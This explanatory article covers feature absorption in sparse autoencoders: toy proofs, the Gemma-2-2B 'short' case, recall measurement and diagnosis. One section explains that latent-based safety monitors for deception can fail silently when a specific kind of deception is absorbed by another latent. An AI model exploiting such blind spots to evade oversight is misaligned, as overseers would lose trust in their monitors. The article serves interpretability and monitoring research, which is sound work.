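# Feature absorption and its consequences for circuit analysis, probing and safety monitoring

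## What feature absorption is and why sparse dictionaries produce it

Feature absorption is a failure of sparse autoencoders, the networks that interpretability researchers use to break a language model's internal activations into units that people can interpret. A unit may appear to represent a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", yet fail to activate on certain words that start with S. On those words, a more specific unit, such as one for the word "short", represents the general concept instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the failure, traced it to the training objective and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. The language model still represents that "short" starts with S and can still name the letter, so the fault is in the autoencoder. It is hard to notice because researchers often judge a unit by the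 inputs that activate it most strongly, and those inputs can all fit the label.

### Dictionaries, probes and hierarchies

At each layer, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called the activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present. Here, a *feature* is a concept as the model represents it. Models appear to represent many more features than a vector has coordinates, which is possible if the directions overlap slightly. Researchers call this superposition. A single coordinate then responds to many unrelated concepts, so identifying the concepts requires finding their directions.

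A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for them without labels. Its encoder turns an activation a into values for a large set of units, the latents, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

f = σ(E a + b)

â = D f + d

Here f is the list of latent values, E and D are matrices that training adjusts, and b and d are constant offsets. The function σ sets low values to zero. The simplest choice is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A latent fires on an input when its value is above zero. The full set of latents is the dictionary. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value. The standard design does not require the two directions to match.

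Training minimizes the loss ‖a − â‖² + λS. The squared distance measures reconstruction error, and S penalizes latent activity with weight λ. In the classic design, S is the L1 norm, the sum of the latent values. People usually report sparsity as L0, which *Tree SAE* (2026) defines as the average number of active latents per sample over a dataset; a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary. Some designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values on each input, while a BatchTopK autoencoder keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

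A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of a model component, usually a layer's feed-forward block, from that component's input. This makes it useful for tracing circuits, because it approximates a step of the computation, whereas an SAE represents the activations at one point in the model.

To check whether a latent fires where it should, researchers need labelled examples and something to compare it with. The usual comparison is a linear probe, a simple classifier (typically logistic regression) trained with labels on the model's activations. A dense linear probe can use the full activation, and its weights point along or close to the model's direction for the concept. A k-sparse probe can use only k latents. Chanin and colleagues choose them by training a probe with an L1 penalty and keeping the k latents with the largest weights, then fit an ordinary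 probe on those alone. Latents and probes can then be compared on precision (the share of firings that are correct), recall (the share of true cases on which the classifier fires) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

Absorption concerns pairs of features in a hierarchy, where the parent is present whenever the child is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "short", and "dog" is a parent of "golden retriever". The relation is between concepts, and the firing patterns of latents are an unreliable guide to it. Several methods label a latent a parent if it fires wherever some other latent fires. *Tree SAE* shows that this test tends to pick out latents that fire very often and make them parents of many others, including unrelated ones. Absorption also makes the test miss real pairs, because if the latent for "starts with S" doesn't fire on "short", the test will overlook that pair.

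### A worked example with two features

Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors giving the directions of a parent feature and its child. An input contains p alone, p + c, or neither, so the child never appears without the parent.

The faithful dictionary has one latent for each feature. The parent latent's encoder and decoder both equal p, and the child latent's both equal c. On the input p + c, both latents fire with value 1, so L0 and L1 are both 2.

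The child's decoder can instead be (p + c)/√2, which also has length one. The child's latent then reconstructs p + c by itself when it fires at √2. An encoder of √2·c gives that value on p + c and 0 on p. The parent's latent must stay off on p + c, or the reconstruction would contain p twice. An encoder of p − c keeps it off, because the dot product with p + c is 1 − 1 = 0. The latent still fires on p alone, where the dot product is 1.

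| | Faithful pair | Absorbing pair |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent on p | 1 | 1 |
| Child latent on p | 0 | 0 |
| Parent latent on p + c | 1 | 0 |
| Child latent on p + c | 1 | √2 |
| L0 on p + c | 2 | 1 |
| L1 on p + c | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is lower for the dictionary with the gap. If the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, the gap reduces the average L1 from 0.30 to about 0.27 and the average L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. These reductions are small, but no other part of the loss increases to offset them.

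The parent's latent now fires only when p occurs by itself. Its precision is still 100 per cent, but its recall has dropped to 80 per cent. Its decoder direction is still p, so someone who inspects that direction, or reads the inputs on which the latent fires, will find nothing wrong. The fault is in the encoder and shows only on inputs where the latent should fire but doesn't.

A hard limit on the number of active latents creates the same incentive. If only one latent may fire on p + c, the faithful pair has to leave out p or c and has a squared error of 1, whereas the absorbing pair has no error. The hierarchy matters in both cases. If c could appear without p, the child's latent would add p to the reconstruction where p is absent, which would increase the error. This never happens because p is always present when c is.

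### What the toy experiments and the proof establish

The example shows that a dictionary with a gap can score better. Chanin and colleagues tested whether training produces such a dictionary. They built artificial activations from four features in a 50-dimensional space, all at right angles to each other and all with strength 1 when present. The first feature appeared with probability 0.25 and each of the other three with probability 0.05. They then trained an SAE on 100 million of these activations, using exactly four latents and an L1 penalty. The task was easy because the features were not in superposition.

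When the four features appeared independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, with the correct encoder and decoder. When the second feature could appear only with the first, still at an overall rate of 5 per cent, the SAE learned the absorbing pair. The first feature's latent kept a correct decoder, but its encoder switched it off whenever the second feature was present, and the second feature's latent had a decoder that summed both directions. The SAE still recovered the two features outside the hierarchy perfectly. Co-occurrence alone does not explain the change, because in the independent run the first feature was present by chance in a quarter of the inputs that contained the second. The second feature appeared without the first in the other three quarters, and a merged latent would have been wrong on all of those inputs.

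A BatchTopK autoencoder showed the same pattern without an L1 term. This toy example had twelve features: a parent with probability 0.4, a child present in 60 per cent of the parent's appearances, and ten independent features with probability 0.15 each. The autoencoder was limited to an average of two active latents per input. Inputs contain 2.14 true features on average, slightly over that limit, and merging the child with its parent lowers the average to 1.90.

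The paper's proof covers the L1 case. It describes a continuous path from the faithful pair to the absorbing pair, with a parameter δ running from 0 to 1. The parent's encoder is p − δc and its decoder p; the child's encoder is c and its decoder c + δp. On p + c the parent's latent has value 1 − δ and the child's has value 1, and together they write (1 − δ)p + c + δp, which equals p + c for every δ. If parent and child occur together with probability q, and the parent occurs alone with probability r, the expected L1 is

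q(2 − δ) + r

and its slope in δ is −q. Every step towards absorption lowers the loss, provided that the pair ever occurs together.

The proof makes strong assumptions. Features are at right angles, with fixed strength and no offsets, the child never appears alone, and the other latents already work perfectly. The proof also compares dictionaries only along this one path. Because the loss falls along the path away from the faithful dictionary, that dictionary is not a minimum. This does not prove that training from a random start must end at full absorption; the evidence for that comes from experiments. The proof also overstates the incentive to absorb, because it lets the child's decoder grow longer as δ rises. The child's latent value can then stay at 1 while its contribution to the output grows, so L1 on p + c falls from 2 to 1. With the decoder held at length one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1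 + δ²), which falls only from 2 to √2 but still falls at every step, so the conclusion holds.

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) treat SAEs, transcoders and related designs as one optimisation problem and relate absorption to the points where training can get stuck. In their example, a dictionary has one latent for dogs, which should respond to border collies, golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. They prove that if an encoder can produce this firing pattern, an encoder can also produce an absorbed one, in which some breed has its own latent and the "dog" latent responds only to the other breeds. Such patterns correspond to partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss while the firing pattern stays the same.

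Tang and colleagues treat absorption as a solution where training can get stuck, with a worse loss than the best solution. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, absorption has a better loss than the faithful solution. A better optimiser could help a dictionary escape absorption on the first account, but on the second it would only reach absorption sooner. The second account looks stronger for the simple case of one parent and one child feature, because the absorbing pair has the better loss in the toy model. Tang and colleagues use an approximate loss that considers each feature in isolation, which leaves out the co-occurrence that drives the toy result. Their framework does make explicit that transcoders are open to the same failure.

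*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) comes closer to a language model than a four-feature example does, with a synthetic benchmark of 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Of these features, 10,880 belong to hierarchies where a child can fire only if its parent does. The best SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when each latent served as a classifier for its closest feature. Logistic-regression probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Every feature in the benchmark is a linear direction by construction, so nonlinear concepts cannot explain the shortfall. However, the shortfall is not a measure of absorption, because the dictionaries had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and a shortage of latents also causes errors.

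### Partial absorption

In the first toy model each feature had the same strength every time it appeared. Real features vary, and the absorbing latent handles variation badly, because it writes p and c in a fixed ratio. Chanin and colleagues repeated the hierarchical experiment with a little variation in the parent's strength and recorded these latent values:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
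|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

They call this partial absorption. The numbers are consistent with the child's and parent's latents each writing part of p. If the child's decoder has length one, a value of 1.27 that writes one unit of c also writes about 0.78 units of p. The parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.22 when the parent's strength is 1.00, and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the strength is 0.75, the child's latent writes slightly too much p, and the parent's latent stays at zero because it cannot take a negative value to correct the excess.

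L1 on the full-strength input is 1.49, still well below the faithful pair's 2, while L0 is unchanged because two latents fire in both cases. If someone uses the parent's latent as a detector, whether it counts as having fired on such an input now depends on the threshold. A threshold of zero catches the weak value of 0.22, but a threshold of half the latent's normal value misses it.

The hierarchy does not have to be strict either. In a further run, the child appeared with the parent 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 on inputs that contained both features, compared with 1.00 on the parent alone. Many real concepts usually but not always occur together, and this run suggests that such pairs can weaken a latent too, though the parent's latent never dropped to zero in the examples the paper lists.

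### The word "short"

The true features of a real model are unknown, so a claim of absorption needs indirect evidence. The most detailed case in Chanin and colleagues uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. They chose the first letter of a word as the concept because the right answer is unambiguous. Each prompt gave a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word.

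In one layer 3 dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S". It has an F1 of 0.81 and aligns with the probe far better than any other latent. On a prompt containing a series of S-words, it fired on every one except "short". The model had the information, since the probe can classify words of this kind and the model can spell them. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", fired instead.

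The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) Someone skimming a list of probe-aligned latents might miss a value that low. But on "short", latent 1085 fired at about five times latent 6510's strength, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. The toy model is misleading here because the parent's direction made up half of what its absorbing latent wrote, whereas it is only a small part of latent 1085, which is mostly about something else.

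To test whether the model uses that small part, the researchers ran an ablation, setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back into the activation so that inserting the SAE did not alter the model's output. On "short", removing latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while removing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

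This result could also have arisen without absorption. If later layers looked up a word's letters from its identity, a latent for the word "short" would matter to any spelling task, and its overlap with the probe could be an accident. To test this, the researchers projected the probe direction out of latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The remaining part of the latent no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 therefore supported the answer through its component along the "starts with S" direction, as absorption predicts but the lookup explanation does not.

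A *main latent* is the latent, or small set of latents, that appears to track the parent concept, here 6510. An *absorbing latent* is the more specific one that carries the parent's direction when the main latent is inactive, here 1085. This example covers only one word in one dictionary, and the researchers picked it because it was clear. They then built a formal absorption metric from the same three elements, an inactive main latent, a successful probe and an ablation, and applied it to hundreds of SAEs.

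### Splitting, hedging and a second meaning of "absorption"

Feature splitting, in which a concept is spread over several latents, is not in itself a defect. In a layer 0 dictionary of the same collection, Chanin and colleagues found two latents that align with the probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that begin with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Both are easy to find and represent only the letter, and together they can replace a single "starts with L" latent. The finer division is an advantage for some purposes.

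*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) distinguishes feature splitting from absorption by the sets of inputs that activate each latent. In splitting, the inputs that activate a broad latent are approximately the union of the inputs that activate several narrower ones, with little overlap between them. In absorption, the parent concept's latent doesn't fire on some inputs that belong to the child concept, even though those inputs also belong to the parent concept.

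In practice, a k-sparse probe can distinguish feature splitting from absorption. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For the letter N, even the second latent barely changed the score. Chanin and colleagues count a gain of more than 0.03 as a split, and they report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. An absorbing latent usually raises F1 by less than the threshold because it recovers too few of the missed cases. For example, adding latent 1085 to a detector for "starts with S" recovers "short" and its variants, but the next missing word needs another latent, which someone has to find first. The difference is still one of degree. Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as a problematic form of splitting, and a child feature that made up a large share of its parent's cases could raise F1 enough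 to count as a split.

Feature hedging is easier to confuse with absorption, because it can arise from the same hierarchy. *Feature Hedging* (2025) trains an SAE with a single latent on a parent feature and a child feature that appears in a fifth of the cases where the parent does. An SAE with two latents would show absorption here, but the single latent mixes the two features, and its similarity to the child is about a quarter of its similarity to the parent in both the encoder and the decoder. In absorption, the main latent's encoder contains the child with a negative sign, while its decoder doesn't contain the child. A hedged latent of this kind also fires more strongly when the child is present, whereas a main latent with absorption fires weakly or not at all.

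*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses *absorption* in a different sense, for the collapse of a family of children, such as apple, banana and pear, into a single shared direction for fruit. If k children are active at once and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, one parent latent gives a lower loss than k child latents when the sparsity penalty λ on each active latent exceeds α²k/(k − 1). The parent's latent then fires and the children have none of their own, which is close to the reverse of the "short" case. Zhang and colleagues note that their sense differs from the older one. A threshold or rate from one line of work does not apply to the other.

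### Classifiers, monitors and circuits

How much a gap matters depends on how the latent is used. Gaps reduce recall when latents are used as classifiers, for example to sort documents by topic or to find every sentence in a corpus that mentions a place. The missed cases may not be random, because they are the specific cases that have their own latents, and a test set without those cases will not show the loss.

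Safety monitoring relies more heavily on what it means when a latent is inactive. If a latent seems to track deception, an operator would like to treat its inactivity as a sign that the model is not deceiving anyone. With absorption, the latent could also be inactive because a particular kind of deception has its own latent, which carries the general deception direction. Chanin and colleagues name bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where users need confidence that a latent tracks a behaviour fully. Their evidence comes from first letters, where labels are certain and easy to obtain. Nobody has labels of that quality for deception, so gaps in what a latent detects are harder to find and harder to rule out.

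Circuit analysis explains a model's behaviour using latents as nodes. An attribution graph, for instance, maps how the latents active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. On a prompt containing the word "short", the graph would have no node for "starts with S", and the path to the answer would run through a node labelled "short". A reader could easily conclude that the model had memorised that word's spelling, when it was using the same first-letter direction as for every other S-word. Across many prompts, a single mechanism would look like a collection of special cases, and describing it fully would take many more latents than the concept seems to need.

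## Measuring how often a latent misses its concept

Anyone who plans to rely on a latent can measure how often it misses its concept by stating the concept, collecting labelled cases without using the latent, choosing an activation threshold, and computing precision and recall. The result counts every miss, whatever its cause, so finding the cause takes further tests.

### The four steps

The first step is to write a definition of the concept, because a latent's label is often a poor guide. Usually a language model wrote the label after reading some inputs on which the latent fires. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write test texts, and when they added such labels to its prompts, the texts activated the latents less often. They suspect that some labels were too general. The definition should describe what the user needs to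 detect, even if the latent turns out to track something narrower. It should also specify whether the test counts passages or tokens. If a latent fires on only one of several relevant tokens in a passage, the passage counts as a hit, but in a test that counts tokens the other relevant tokens are misses.

The positive cases must come from a source other than the latent's own firings, because a set built from those firings contains no misses. They can come from existing annotated data or from randomly chosen text labelled by people or a language model. The negative cases should include hard ones, such as text about wolves for a "dog" latent, because easy negatives make precision look better than it is.

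The simplest threshold is zero, so that any activity counts as firing. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, use a higher one, counting a latent as firing only when it reaches 60 per cent of its maximum. A higher threshold lowers recall and usually raises precision, and it turns the weak firings left by partial absorption into misses. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports such weakening, which it calls soft absorption, even in SAEs designed to learn hierarchies. Choosing the threshold on the same labelled cases used to compute the scores will make the scores too high, so each step needs its own set.

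Suppose a latent fires on 150 of 200 positive cases and on 10 of 800 negative ones. Its precision is 150/160, or 94 per cent, and its recall is 150/200, or 75 per cent. Precision depends on the proportion of positive cases. If only one input in a thousand contains the concept in actual use, the latent will fire on 0.75 positive cases and about 12.5 negative ones per thousand inputs, so its precision falls to about 6 per cent. Recall doesn't depend on this proportion, but it does depend on which positive cases are in the set.

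### Why top-activating examples hide misses

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) calls a latent's precision its specificity and its recall its sensitivity. Someone who reads only the inputs on which a latent fires can estimate its precision but not its recall, because the inputs where it misses the concept are never among them. A list of the strongest firings doesn't fully test precision either, because it leaves out the weak ones.

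Automated labelling can also overlook cases where a latent fails to activate on its concept. In the usual process described in *DECODE* (2026), a language model writes explanations of a latent from its activating examples, and a set of metrics scores them. *DECODE* classes a latent as well explained when the explanations capture the pattern its activating examples share, so a latent that misses many instances of its concept can still qualify. Some scoring methods also include random text that does not activate the latent, but this helps little when the concept is rare. If one passage in a thousand contains the concept, a hundred random passages have less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one instance.

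Intruder tests don't require explanations of latents. A judge sees several inputs that activate a latent and one intruder that doesn't, and has to identify the intruder. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) draws the activating inputs from different deciles of activation strength, and people were right 78 per cent of the time on the strongest decile. Including weak activations makes this a better test of precision. But the latent fired on every input except the intruder, so a good score gives no information about inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the latent.

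Jedryszek and Crook describe a latent in Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, that passes an intruder test but may have low recall. It fires on the amino acid histidine in the HRD motif, a three-part sequence found in enzymes called kinases. In proteins that contain the motif, it fired on no other histidine, but it fired on only 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the corpus. Its recall is 39 per cent if the concept is any HRD sequence. However, so short a sequence can also occur by chance in proteins that aren't kinases, so if the concept is the working motif of a kinase, some of the other 14 may not be misses.

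### First-letter results across Gemma Scope

The largest set of precision and recall measurements comes from Chanin and colleagues' first-letter study, which found the "short" case. They tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents across all layers of Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to that letter's probe and scored it as a classifier on the 20 per cent of tokens held out from the probe's training.

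No dictionary matched the probes on F1, though scores varied widely between dictionaries. Poor choice of latents probably does not explain the gap, because in most cases one latent was clearly the closest to the probe, and choosing latents with a k-sparse probe limited to a single latent gave nearly identical scores. The probes also had the advantage of learning from labels, so the gap does not measure absorption alone.

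Latents from dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those from dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have low precision and high recall. A latent from a very sparse dictionary is therefore likely to look excellent to someone reading the examples it fires on, while missing many cases of its concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same trade-off in synthetic data with known features.

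Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the best L0 differs by letter. For many letters it was around 30 to 50, but for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest L0 available. A dictionary with an L0 in the favourable range can still produce a mediocre classifier. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports a latent for the letter S in a TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its recall is 0.77 and its precision is 0.76, so it misses nearly a quarter of the tokens that start with S, and nearly a quarter of its firings are on other tokens.

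### From spelling to abstract concepts

With spelling, a researcher can check every token in the vocabulary instead of a sample, and the children are easy to list because they are mostly words. The spelling results show that latents which look like clean detectors can have low recall in widely used dictionaries. They don't give a miss rate for concepts such as deception or neuroscience. These concepts have unclear boundaries, their children are harder to list, and a model may represent them along several directions. Their miss rate could be higher or lower than the rate for letters.

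Grammatical categories are more abstract but still have dependable labels. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) uses treebanks, collections of grammatically annotated text, to test groups of latents selected for each part of speech. A group counts as firing if any of its latents fires. On a controlled set of sentences, recall was generally very high and precision was limited. Pooling would be expected to have this effect, because each added latent can catch cases the others miss but also adds its own false alarms. A group can therefore have high recall even if none of its latents does individually.

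The main evidence for topics comes from work in *Circuits Updates*, which describes it as preliminary. The team tested latents that Anthropic had earlier presented as examples of interpretable units in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. A latent counted as detecting its concept in a snippet if it fired anywhere in the snippet. The Golden Gate Bridge appeared too rarely to give enough data, but the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions were silent on most of the snippets that contained their concept, including some rated highly relevant. For example, the brain-science latent did not fire on a passage about axon growth in the central nervous system, and the tourist-attraction latent did not fire on one about Angkor Wat.

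These latents ranked in the top 0.1 to 10 per cent of their dictionaries by the number of relevant snippets on which they fired, so they were not unusually poor. For tourist attractions, the team found another latent, for descriptions of the history of such places, that fired on every snippet rated 9 or above. Its recall was no longer perfect when they lowered the rating cut-off, so measured recall also depends on how relevant a text must be to count as a case. The most responsive latents for the other two concepts still missed some snippets. One was hard to interpret, and the other seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects. Loose labels probably account for part of the low recall, but the misses would matter just as much to someone who wanted to find all text about neuroscience.

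### Feature sensitivity

Labelled data are expensive, and most latents have no ready-made test set. Tian and colleagues therefore measure *feature sensitivity*, the probability that a latent fires on new texts that resemble its activating examples ("feature" here means a latent). They show a language model the activating examples and have it write the new texts. A prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the latent's description instead, but if the latent then doesn't fire, either the description or the latent may be at fault.

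For each latent, the researchers collected 15 short extracts from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were those on which the latent fired most strongly, and the other five were a sample weighted by activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts like these extracts, and the latent's sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which it fired. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents tested had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The paper describes this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, though the 82 are only 6 per cent of the group.

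Poor test texts could have produced the same result, so annotators compared texts with a latent's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83 per cent of texts that had activated it. Eight highly interpretable latents had a sensitivity of zero, and the test itself may be at fault for three of them, because the generated passages began with the word that should have activated the latent, with no context before it.

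Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs on two models. At a fixed dictionary size, sensitivity rose with L0, consistent with the recall results for first letters. The averages exclude latents that fired too rarely to give 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the text. These exclusions removed 51 per cent of the latents sampled at the smallest dictionary size and 79 per cent at the largest.

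A high sensitivity score is weak evidence against absorption. If a "dog" latent never fires on golden retrievers, none of its 15 examples will mention them. The prompt also tells the language model to match the diversity of the examples and avoid new kinds of variation, which makes it less likely to produce the cases that absorption would hide. A low score does indicate that the latent misses some inputs very similar to those on which it fires.

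Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, start from a text on which a latent fires and test whether it still fires on a paraphrase. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and varied the number of latents and the limit k separately. Latents that fire on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations, which they call rare, had these average sensitivities:

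| Factor varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Huang and colleagues found that dictionary size barely mattered and that allowing more active latents lowered sensitivity, whereas Tian and colleagues found that allowing more raised it. Rarity doesn't explain the disagreement, since even Huang and colleagues' "rare" latents fire far more often than Tian and colleagues' minimum of 15 examples in 2 million tokens. A likelier reason is the choice of starting texts. Tian and colleagues mostly start with texts where a latent fires most strongly, while Huang and colleagues include firings that barely made it into the top k, and a larger k admits more of those. Paraphrasing eliminated 94.1 per cent of the firings closest to the cut-off, but only 0.6 per cent of those farthest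 from it. Some of these losses are legitimate, because a latent for a particular word should stop firing when a paraphrase replaces that word. Still, if every non-zero activation is treated as a detection, the weakest detections are likely to depend on wording.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose a latent fires on all 300 cases in a random sample of its concept. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so we can be 95 per cent confident that the latent misses at most about 1 per cent of cases. In general, seeing no misses in n cases gives a 95 per cent upper bound of roughly 3/n. A single miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

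The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and come from the same mix of inputs the latent will be used on. Three hundred sentences from ten documents carry less information than three hundred independent sentences. Amino acids in one protein are not independent either, so Jedryszek and Crook resample whole proteins when they compute confidence intervals.

Even a sound bound of 1 per cent leaves room for a latent that always misses one particular child concept. If the child makes up 0.5 per cent of cases, a latent that never fires on it still has an overall recall of up to 99.5 per cent. The chance that 300 random cases include no example of the child is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent. Larger random samples help only slowly:

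| Child's share of cases | Chance that 300 cases include none | Cases needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Cases needed to expect 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | below 0.001% | 59 | 600 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 | 3,000 |
| 0.5% | 22% | 598 | 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 2,995 | 30,000 |

Collecting cases of each suspected child directly takes much less work. When absorption silences a latent on most of a child's cases, a few examples are enough to reveal it. Even if the latent misses only half of the cases, it will fire on all ten examples in a group only about once in a thousand tries. At ten examples per child, testing 100 candidate children takes 1,000 cases. If the latent has an ordinary miss rate of 5 per cent everywhere, about 40 of the 100 groups will contain at least one miss by chance, but only about one group in a thousand will contain four or more. Groups with several misses are therefore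 worth testing again with more cases.

A sample built this way contains far more of the rare children than real use does, so it doesn't give overall recall directly. The estimate of overall recall is the sum of each child's recall multiplied by its share of real cases, with an extra group for cases that belong to none of the listed children. A separate random sample provides the shares and shows whether the latent misses unlisted cases.

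### Listing candidate child concepts

A reference work or a language model can supply a first list of subtopics. Zhang and colleagues took some of their concept families from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. A forum post, *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, describes testing each latent on three phrases for each of five sub-components of its concept. Only about 35 per cent of the latents analysed fired across all five. Some of the others were more specific than expected.

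The list should have separate entries for named entities, because a well-known place, person or organisation may have its own latent. For a tourist-attraction latent, it should include individual sites such as Angkor Wat as well as types such as museums and temples. Single words are also worth testing, since they too may have their own latents. A practical choice is the most frequent words in the positive cases, along with their capitalised and plural forms, since the latent that fired in place of the expected one on "short" also fired on "SHORT".

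Someone who works in only one language can easily leave other languages off the list. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that first-letter latents missed 327 Indonesian verbs with the prefixes ber- or meN- that the probes had classified correctly. Absorption accounted for only seven of those misses, but all of them matter to a user who needs the detector to work on Indonesian text. The same paper finds that the latents which take over from a letter's latent often represent concepts that overlap with the letter but are not strict children of it. The list should therefore include categories that cut across the concept, such as legal documents or computer code for a latent that detects threats.

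Further entries can come from the dictionary. When the main latent misses a case, one can look for other active latents whose decoder directions resemble the probe's, and read the inputs on which they fire. The resemblance may be slight. In most of the cases that Chanin and colleagues detected, the absorbing latent's cosine similarity to the probe was only about 0.05 to 0.15. These latents help in deciding what to test next, but the labels for the new cases still have to come from an independent source.

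## Telling absorption apart from other causes of a miss

A recall test produces a list of inputs that contain the concept but don't activate the latent. The right fix depends on the cause. Lowering the threshold recovers some misses, and adding a second latent recovers others. If the model doesn't represent the concept on those inputs, no latent will detect it there.

### Six explanations for a silent latent

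Most of the comparison relies on a dense linear probe for the concept. Let p be the probe's direction, scaled to length one. The dot product a·p measures how much of that direction the activation a contains, and an SAE splits this amount exactly into four parts:

a·p = main latents + other latents + decoder offset + reconstruction error

A latent's part is its value multiplied by the dot product of its decoder direction with p. If the main latent's value is zero, its part is also zero, so the direction must come from the other three parts or be missing from the activation.

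| Explanation | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| The model doesn't represent the concept on this input | The dense probe fails, and so does the model on a task that needs the concept |
| The threshold is too high | The latent has a value below the threshold, in proportion to a small a·p |
| Splitting | One more latent raises the F1 of a k-sparse probe by more than 0.03 |
| Hedging | The main latent's encoder and decoder both contain part of another feature |
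| Loss in reconstruction | The probe succeeds on the activation but fails on the SAE's reconstruction of it |
| Absorption | A more specific latent supplies the direction, and removing it changes the model's answer |

The same miss can have more than one explanation. The dictionary may also have no main latent for the concept, in which case there is nothing to absorb. *Tree SAE* counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

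A failed probe doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because the probe may have had too few examples or the model may represent the concept nonlinearly. The model's own performance helps show whether it has the information. Chanin and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B names first letters accurately for both short and long tokens, so a lack of this information is unlikely to explain many of the misses.

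The threshold may be part of the dictionary. Gemma Scope uses the JumpReLU activation function, which sets a latent to zero unless its value exceeds a threshold learned in training. The latent's value before thresholding shows how close it came to firing. Partial absorption also leaves weak values, but then a·p is of normal size and other latents make up the main latent's shortfall.

Hedging is harder to recognise as the cause of a miss, because in the usual parent-and-child example it makes a latent fire more strongly on the child. Misses are more likely when two features are negatively correlated. *Feature Hedging* trained a single latent on two features, the second of which appeared in 10 per cent of inputs with the first and 20 per cent of inputs without it. The latent learned the first feature minus some of the second, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't correct this. Such a latent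 fires more weakly on an input with both features, and a threshold can turn the weak firing into a miss. Hedging differs from absorption in that the negative component appears in the decoder as well as the encoder.

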